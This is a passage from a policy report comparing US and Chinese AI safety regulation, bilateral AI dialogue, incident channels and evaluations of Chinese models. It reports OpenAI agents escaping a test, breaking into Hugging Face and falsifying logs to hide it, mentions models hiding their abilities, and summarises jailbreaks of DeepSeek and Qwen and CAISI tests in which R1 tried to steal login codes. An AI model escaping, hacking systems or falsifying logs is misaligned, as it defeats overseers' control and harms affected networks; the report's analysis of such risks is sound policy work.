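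This pattern arises mainly because the duties apply to public-facing services. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), also translated as the Interim Measures, exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and run it internally for months before any duty under the measures begins. If such a model broke out during a test, as OpenAI's did, the developer would not have breached the Interim Measures, though it might well have broken laws against hacking.

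The exemption only partly shields the biggest developers, because most of them run public chatbots. Once a company offers a service, inspectors can ask how it trained the underlying model, but they have no view of the model while it is being trained. In version 3.0, TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao told The Indian Express that nobody outside the company has an enforceable right to observe those checks.

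Open-weight models are a larger gap in the rules. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Zhao pointed out that releasing weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. TC260 warns in version 3.0 that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that no developer can repair every copy. The American framework also leaves out open models, so neither national government reliably reviews them before release.

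### Signs of easing

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and issued the final text three months later, with six other agencies. The changes nearly all favoured companies:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Covered the development of products for the public as well as their use | Exempts research that does not lead to a public service |
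| Security assessment | Every generative AI service for the public | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise society |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Banned output | Retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Act promptly, with no fixed deadline |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan under the measures themselves | No separate fine; other statutes apply |

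Some of these changes fixed flaws in the draft. No company could guarantee the truth of the billions of web pages that go into a large model, so the original duty would have either stopped development or led companies to ignore the law. The exemption for research matters most for frontier safety, because it means the measures don't cover the period in which a model might first deceive or escape. The ban on political content changed little.

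The new signatories probably help explain the result. The CAC published the draft alone, but the final text was also signed by the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the science, education and industry ministries. In it, the agencies commit the state to encouraging innovation and to "inclusive, prudent" regulation.

The CAC softened the draft after asking for and receiving comments, as agencies in Washington regularly do, so the change does not count as a broken or withdrawn promise. It shows that Chinese regulators make concessions to other interests before a rule becomes final, even though no independent court can overrule them.

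The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft of a comprehensive AI law for submission to the legislature. Its 2025 plan omitted the draft and referred only in general terms to legislation for the healthy development of AI. According to Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), China still had no dedicated AI statute on 1 December 2026, and no consensus on whether it needs one.

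By dropping the law from the plan, the government withdrew an aim it had published two years running. This drew far less attention than Trump's revocation of Biden's order, because the State Council never had to announce or defend a repeal. The practical loss was also smaller, since no company was released from an existing duty. However, legislative deadlock is a much weaker excuse in Beijing than in Washington. Congress has often failed to agree on AI legislation, whereas China's legislature does not normally block what the Party leadership wants, so China would probably have an AI law if the leadership had made one a priority.

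Waiting is reasonable because AI changes every few months, so a statute risks fixing the wrong categories in law, while the CAC can revise its measures much faster. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. This suggests that such legislation is still a goal, but Sun gave no date and was speaking to a foreign audience.

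### Signs of tightening

While the general law stalled, regulators turned to agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planners and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, TC260 published a practice guide on deploying agents safely, and on 18 September it opened consultation on another about developing them.

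An appendix to version 3.0 says that the organisation running an agent should give it a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a human approve its most dangerous actions. When the agent is taken out of service, the organisation should cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. These measures would reduce the damage from a badly behaved agent, but they work best when the agent cannot get round its permissions, and the most capable models have begun to get round theirs.

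The most important change may be a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which officials have begun drafting, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike the practice guides, it would bind companies directly. If it covers agents that evade human control, companies will have an enforceable duty to address one of China's stated fears about frontier AI.

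Courts have also begun to apply existing law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first set of opinions on AI disputes, in 24 articles. It made fault the normal basis for liability and told judges to consider how autonomous a system was, what risks the company could have foreseen and what precautions it took. TC260's list could make it harder for a developer to claim that an escape was unforeseeable, because a national committee had already described one. But the court limited strict product liability to AI in physical form, such as robots and cars, so anyone harmed by a software agent would still have to prove that someone was at fault.

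The regulator's failure to write a duty on loss of control was largely a choice. It took the rules on companion services from draft to legal force in under seven months, so it has had time since September 2024 to write at least a modest duty, such as a requirement to report when a model escapes a test.

That choice may be sincere. Nobody has a dependable test for a model that hides its abilities, so a rule that demanded one might produce only paperwork. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories also see an existential threat as distant because the technology is still immature, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the newspaper that AI is advancing faster in the United States, so people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things. But a reporting duty would avoid both objections, because it requires no new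 science and almost no work if escapes are rare.

### CnAISDA and the missing supervision system

In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for an oversight system for AI safety, and many observers expected China to create a testing institute like those in Britain and the United States. In February 2025, on the margins of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they described as China's counterpart to those institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents, found that CnAISDA was a different sort of body.

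CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. Its hub is Tsinghua University in Beijing, which supplies its address and telephone number. The other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests. The coalition's Chinese name also suggests a balance between development and safety. It translates as a research network for AI "development and safety", while the English name puts safety first.

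CnAISDA's influential leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Some of them appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. In its founding document, CnAISDA calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might endanger humanity. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has government backing.

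But in its first year CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The lack of a Chinese website is weak evidence that CnAISDA did not intend to supervise Chinese developers. Its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad. It did not test frontier models itself, but some of its members did. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI in July 2025, together with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory also used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

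Singer and colleagues thought that the government supported the group mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. They also saw signs in a recent speech by Xi that the group was influencing the leadership and might help bring about regulation. An organisation that leaders sponsor for diplomatic reasons may still give them ideas they later adopt.

CnAISDA does not seem to have become a domestic supervisor since then. The main safety documents of 2026 came from the CAC, the ministries and TC260. For version 3.0, TC260 drew on research institutes, companies and the CAC's technical centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). If a supervision system is taking shape, it is developing from the CAC, the internet regulator, which has staff, legal powers and years of practice in controlling content.

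China compares poorly with the United States here. CAISI, the American body, cannot block a release, but it has its own staff and tests frontier models. China has no public equivalent for the most serious risks. It has not yet met the Third Plenum's aim, but it has until 2029 to do so.

Adoption targets, by contrast, have numbers and dates. In August 2025 the State Council launched its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). The plan covers industry, logistics, medicine, education and government. More than 700 million people in China already used generative AI by the end of June 2026, so the targets are plausible. Local officials have a figure and a deadline for spreading AI, but no comparable figure for how safe it has to be. The targets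 also make the guidance on agents more important, since the government is asking the whole economy to adopt systems whose "operational loss of control" its own regulators warn about.

### Two readings of the same rules

On one reading, China is the stricter country. Its national government has binding rules on training data, pre-launch assessment, labelling and companion services, and it punishes companies that ignore them. The US federal government requires nothing comparable of private developers. China's regulatory system covers well over a thousand services, so the country does more than talk about AI safety.

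On the other reading, Beijing advertises its concern about dangers other than the ones it regulates. When journalists asked in September 2026 about American researchers' warnings of extinction, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was strengthening safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and he mentioned the release of version 3.0, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was citing guidance as evidence of control, but the rules that carry penalties deal mostly with what chatbots tell people.

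Both readings are right, but how damaging the second is depends on which period of American policy China is compared with. From October 2023 to January 2025, Biden's order imposed a federal duty to report on models that could evade human control, which China has never had. Compared with the United States in that period, China lags on loss of control, the risk it now stresses most. In 2026 neither government has binding rules about loss of control, so the two are roughly level there, and China is well ahead on nearly everything else it regulates.

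The CAC could use the filing system to address more risks than it does now. It can already require companies to submit to tests, demand training records and suspend a service, and it could add questions about deception or hacking to the security assessment without a new statute. To cover models during development or internal use, though, it would have to narrow the research exemption it granted in 2023. The coming standard on agents will be an early sign of whether it is willing to do so. The standard would cover escapes like those of July 2026 only if it applied to tests inside the laboratory, not just to products on sale.

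## Promises the two governments made to each other and to the world

Since 2023, the United States and China have made commitments on AI to each other and to other countries. None is a treaty or carries a penalty, so a government that breaks one risks little more than embarrassment. But a few specify an action and a date, so outsiders can check whether the government kept its promise.

### Bletchley

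The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, at a summit in Britain. They agreed to identify the risks of frontier AI together and to develop their own policies to address them. The policies were to include more transparency from developers, ways to measure what models can do, tools for safety testing, and public bodies able to do such work. The signatories set no deadlines and accepted that each country's approach might differ with its circumstances and laws.

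The Biden administration announced its AI Safety Institute during the summit. Trump kept the institute and renamed it CAISI, but revoked Biden's reporting rule, the main federal source of transparency. China has addressed frontier risks almost entirely through guidance and still has no public state body that tests models for the most serious of them. Neither government broke the declaration, because it allowed signatories to do almost anything.

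On the second day of the summit, a smaller group that included the United States but not China backed a more specific plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, American ministers signed a statement on severe AI risks and their Chinese counterparts did not. In Paris in 2025, of the two, only China signed. Whether a country signs evidently depends a lot on the text and on who is in office, so signatures are a poor measure of how much it cares about safety.

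### China's plans for global governance

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before Bletchley, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. It calls for testing that reflects a system's level of risk, and for AI to remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups and coercive measures that cut countries off from AI supply chains, which clearly refers to the American chip controls of the year before. The initiative mixes promises about China's own conduct with demands on the United States, and China can fall short only on the promises. It does so most clearly on human control, which no binding Chinese rule yet requires developers to maintain.

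Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's advisers published their own plan. Most of its 13 points concern infrastructure, data, standards and help for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessment, shared information about threats and plans for emergencies. The plan is closer to an agenda than a promise, because it invites all countries to do these things and gives no Chinese agency a task or deadline.

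Li also made a more concrete proposal that day, offering to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea at that autumn's APEC summit. At the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). It is unclear whether those partnerships have made the proposed organization a working one. Even if it thrives, it might do little about loss of control, because Li presented it largely as a way to share technology and coordinate rules.

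China wants the United Nations to lead on global rules. On 28 September 2026, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework. He replied that the UN should be the main channel, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Because Beijing can safely support a strong UN role while Trump rejects "globalist regulation", its position is weak evidence that it would let international inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

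The United States has made similarly general promises. In March 2024 it introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. That July the United States in turn co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, keeping a promise Biden and Xi had made near San Francisco the previous November. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, by Keaten and Chan, reported that each side used the talks to complain about the other. American envoys raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese delegation criticised "restrictions and pressure" from Washington. The White House still called the discussions "candid and constructive". The two sides announced no joint measures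 and did not hold another round before Biden left office.

At their last meeting, in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding, that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. With China set on narrowing the American lead in AI, little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, a report from the news agency AFP.

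The nuclear statement is unusually clear that a machine must not make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It probably required little of either government, since the United States had already adopted that policy in 2022 and nobody has produced evidence that Xi wanted to hand the decision to a computer. The statement also leaves open how much AI may do before the decision. A president who learns from an AI system that missiles will land in ten minutes may make the final choice himself and still rely almost entirely on the machine. Outsiders cannot inspect either country's command system, so they cannot confirm that either government is keeping the promise.

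### The 2026 dialogue, from Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi took up AI again in Beijing in mid-May 2026. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The following Tuesday, Guo confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue, TAG24 reported, but the remarks it quoted did not mention a protocol. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed access for American beef but does not mention AI, possibly because the administration had not settled the details.

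The two governments began the dialogue in September, about four months after agreeing to it in May. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

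Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The Chinese list is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American list is a White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| Subject | American text, September | Chinese text, September |
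|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| "Super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use the term | Not among the eight results |

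The texts agree on everything important. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese ministry, in a separate statement on the disputed term, said it "respects the US side's wording", neither adopting the term nor objecting to it. Both governments' AI items omit human control, the principle Xi had raised at the White House that same week, and Bessent's protocol on non-state actors. The governments agreed to talk about risks but did not commit to any particular way of reducing them.

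### What an incident channel needs at home

The channel is the most practical of these commitments, because an AI system that escapes in one country can cause damage in the other within hours. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate attack.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that such a channel would require each government to have a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and assign technical staff to the work. An agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the governments to concentrate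 on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

Neither government has fully built that first domestic layer, since neither has a national rule that specifically requires developers to report a model's escape. General cybersecurity rules may reveal some attacks, but the report often comes from the victim, who may not know that an AI was responsible. Developers can also be slow to find out. VOA noted that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. A government relying on the company might therefore have had nothing to report at first.

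The channel also seems to have been agreed but mostly not yet set up in the autumn. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries were establishing, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Six or seven weeks is not a long delay for a secure line between rivals. The lack of a reporting duty is the larger problem, because either government could impose such a duty without the other's agreement.

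### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent made those remarks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He also said that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That goes further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. But this was his expectation, and no Chinese official text from September or November includes it. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, a move that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed, according to Global Times (2026).

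When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua. Its account includes Xi's remarks on AI safety but no agreement on military AI.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved.

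These are three different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack by a thousand drones that choose their own targets. This would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation. The first version would require a person to be involved in each drone's choice of target. Without a written text, nobody outside the meeting can tell which version Xi accepted, if he accepted any.

No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that Bessent made the agreement up. The agreement would fit Xi's general position on human control, and in May Beijing confirmed Bessent's account of the dialogue within days. But his May protocol never appeared in the official results. His Shenzhen claim is probably true in some form, but its details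 should carry little weight until Beijing confirms them.

Both militaries have reasons to want a loose commitment to human control. Frudd reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills introduced in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military have not passed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. A human would then be involved in every decision but have little real control.

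Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has not said what the regulations would cover. He also said he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

### Which promises outsiders can check

| Commitment | Can outsiders check it? | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Barely; no dates or required measures | Founded a testing body and kept it as CAISI; revoked the reporting rule | Published guidance on frontier risks; no public state testing body for the gravest ones |
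| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Not on human control | Not a party | Tests chatbots mainly for content; no binding duty on loss of control |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Barely; no tasks or dates | Not a party | Issued two more versions of its non-binding framework |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed 2025 | Yes, by its members and work | Not a party | Formed partnerships with 28 nations; safety role unclear |
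| Geneva talks, 2024 | Yes | Attended | Attended |
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | No; command systems are secret | Already its stated policy | No visible change |
| Dialogue agreed in May 2026 | Yes | Held a first round in September | Held a first round in September |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Partly; its existence, but not every message | Still setting it up in November; no federal reporting duty | Still setting it up in November; no specific reporting duty |
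| Exchange of testing practice, November 2026 | Only if either side publishes something | Stated as an expectation | Absent from its official texts |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No; no text, and weapons software is secret | Announced by Bessent; human-control bills not passed | Absent from its official account |

The only promises both governments have clearly kept are their promises to meet. They deserve some credit, since either could have publicly refused, but meeting requires little of them. The commitments that would protect people most, especially those on nuclear launch and military decisions, are also the hardest to check. On this evidence, neither government has broken a promise to the other on AI, and China's record is no worse than America's.

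The promise to hold another round of talks is easy to check because it has a deadline. United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the talks for 27 November and were again preparing for them through the trade consultations. It is unconfirmed whether they took place. If they slipped into December, China would have missed its stated timing of "in November". Washington could still argue that it had complied, since The Korea Times took the American phrase "by November" to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

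Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They are expected to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports in each direction and the future of their trade truce, according to AsiaOne. The expected results include nothing on AI, though the summit would be an obvious place to announce that the incident channel works.

### Knowledge without trust

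Binding agreements between the two countries are unlikely for now, and some analysts think the talks should aim for less. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because doing so is in its own interest, whatever the other does. The talks would be meant to help both sides build safer systems and to let each find out what the other is doing.

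The second purpose addresses the race. If American officials know nothing about Chinese testing, they will assume that China does none and use that as a reason to cut corners themselves. Chinese officials can reason the same way. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards, so neither side has to rely on the other's assurances. If an official claims to test models for deception, the other side can ask how the test works and what happens to a model that fails. Good answers would be hard to improvise, although they would not prove good intentions.

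Sharing test methods is risky because a test for a new capability can also show someone how to build that capability. Sheehan favors sharing techniques that improve safety far more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If direct technical exchange proved too risky, officials could discuss general approaches to testing instead. He thinks the United States has more to offer on frontier safety research, and China on the practical work of registering and testing models.

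He also warned against trading safety for chips, since a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. The current arrangement encourages that trade because Bessent and He Lifeng, their countries' trade negotiators, have run the AI talks alongside talks on tariffs. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested to AFP that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings, which would help.

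Critics worry that talks can take the place of action, since leaders who face demands for rules can point to a dialogue instead. In another Carnegie commentary, Jeffrey Prescott charged that at a Trump-Xi summit the two governments and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action". Bessent counted the military understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, although neither government had written it down.

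The record gives this objection some support. More than two years after Geneva, neither government has adopted a binding safety rule known to have come from their talks. But there is no evidence that either dropped a rule because talks were under way. Trump signed his order on voluntary testing in June, between the first two summits, and the White House Accord four days after Xi left Washington. China released version 3.0 of its safety framework ten days before the two leaders met in Washington. None of these measures is binding, but the talks did not stop them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who has served on the National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, a stronger agreement was not available, and critics who want one would do better to press each government for domestic rules.

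Secrecy is a more immediate obstacle to Sheehan's proposal. It works only if officials describe how they really test models, and the Trump administration has refused to publish its testing framework. China publishes its standards, but outsiders learn little about how regulators apply them to a particular model. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects would require each government to tell its main rival things it has so far kept from its own public.

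## The argument that China is uniquely insincere

The claim that China is uniquely insincere about AI safety rests on four premises:

1. China presents itself as a leader on AI safety.
2. Its practice falls short of its words.
3. Its shortfall is larger than the American one.
4. The best explanation is that Beijing does not hold the goal it states.

The claim needs all four.

### The dispute over *Nature*'s commentary

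In late 2025 the journal *Nature* published a commentary headlined "China is leading the world on AI governance: other countries must engage". It backed China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and urged other governments to "get on board", as quoted in Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance*.

Alex Colville, replying for the China Media Project, agreed that the Trump administration was turning away from global governance, and added that many frontier companies had abandoned the commitments they made at international summits. But he wrote that scientists' dismay at the American retreat "does not make Zhongnanhai's rhetoric more sincere or its governance more effective". Zhongnanhai is the compound in Beijing where China's leaders work.

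Colville is right that American conduct isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders want. But his evidence is much more about the two countries' companies than their governments, so it isn't enough to show that Beijing is less sincere than Washington.

*Nature*'s advice doesn't depend on Beijing's sincerity either. A government could join the new organisation because it expects useful shared rules, whatever China hopes to gain. Colville himself called international cooperation "a must", but he objected to China leading it.

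### What China claims to lead

China does present itself as a leader. MIRI, an American research group that fears human extinction from AI, collected official Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the same speech Xi announced the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed as founding members, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*.

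But Beijing mostly offers to lead on governance, which includes sharing technology with poorer countries, and has not promised to slow its own developers, so "a leader on AI safety" slightly overstates what it claims to be. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American laboratories in September 2026 to pace their development, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said on the podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

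If she is right, a powerful new Chinese model does not in itself contradict anything Beijing has said. But Chinese officials have repeatedly promised to prevent misuse, so a powerful model without safeguards contradicts their statements.

### How Chinese companies perform

Colville's main evidence concerns misuse. He and his colleagues used a simple trick to bypass the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max, and got instructions for making dangerous drugs and weapons. People had used the same trick on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had long since blocked it. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the prompts.

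These tests were informal, and Colville doesn't say how many attempts failed. But according to Colville, DeepSeek's own technical papers report that such attacks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem, yet Colville got his results on the company's website, where that system was presumably running. DeepSeek's figures also suggest that the problem was not equally bad at every Chinese company, since Alibaba's model was less vulnerable.

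Chinese companies have also promised more than they have visibly delivered. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance organised them under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to build internal structures for security. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) also lists data protection and safety research.

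The text closely resembles the commitments that companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. An article in AI Frontiers called compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy worldwide and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. It also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a slightly expanded version of the domestic commitments in July 2025. One critic called the article misleading, saying that the expanded version was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had reported that month on how they had carried out the original promises. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it backed out, though a company's report on its own compliance is also weak evidence that it kept its promises.

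Published test results are a better check on the promise of openness. Two organisations have counted them:

- Concordia AI found in 2026 that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.
- SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

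Concordia's figure is generous to the companies, because a developer counts if it has one result for one model. SemiAnalysis' figure is probably too harsh, because its period begins more than three years before the companies made their promise and it counts minor versions separately. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies, and said that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test. Even so, half of the leading developers published nothing in a year when their models were becoming much more capable. SemiAnalysis also found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

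The public learns little from some of China's safety testing. In July 2025 CAICT, a body under a Chinese ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it has anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers therefore usually can't tell which products have these risks.

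Companies make their own decisions, so their conduct is only partial evidence about the government. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged that corporate documents do not fully represent national policy, though they thought such documents could show how companies apply the rules. Company conduct is more closely linked to the government in China than in the United States, because a Chinese chatbot needs the regulator's acceptance before its public launch. A chatbot that fails a simple misuse test has therefore usually been through an official process that did not catch the weakness. Although this is good evidence about what officials check, it is a poor guide to what the leadership wants, since officials can want a safe product and check it badly.

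The Chinese government's own shortfall is easier to establish. It has named loss of control as a danger since 2024 but still has no binding rule that specifically addresses it. China's practice would therefore fall short of its words even if every Chinese company had an excellent record.

### Whether China's shortfall is larger

The most detailed official comparison comes from CAISI, the American testing centre. Its evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated attack on AI agents, DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login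 codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

TechRepublic also reported that CAISI ran the models from their weights instead of through the companies' own services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI may therefore have compared DeepSeek models without filters to American models that still had their developers' filters. The fairest comparison would be with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that anyone can download, but NIST's summary gives one combined figure for the American models. The true difference in safeguards could be much smaller than 94% against 8%, though it is unlikely to be zero, given what Colville found on DeepSeek's own website.

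Two newer evaluations give a less one-sided picture. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, called the Chinese model's safeguards and security "mixed". Later that month, CAISI (2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

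The assessment of Kimi K3 shows that the Chinese model was weaker at hacking and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in these tests. It doesn't show that American safeguards would have done better, because the testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability.

CAISI is part of a rival government, and its political superiors are open about what they want from it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that American AI dominates. Trump's Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the president's new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security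 Concerns Grow*. Both assessments that followed in July were of Chinese models.

There is also some reason to doubt how CAISI interprets its measurements. In May 2026 it said that Chinese models were falling further behind, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. Although that disagreement was about ability rather than safety, it is a reason to check CAISI's findings against other sources.

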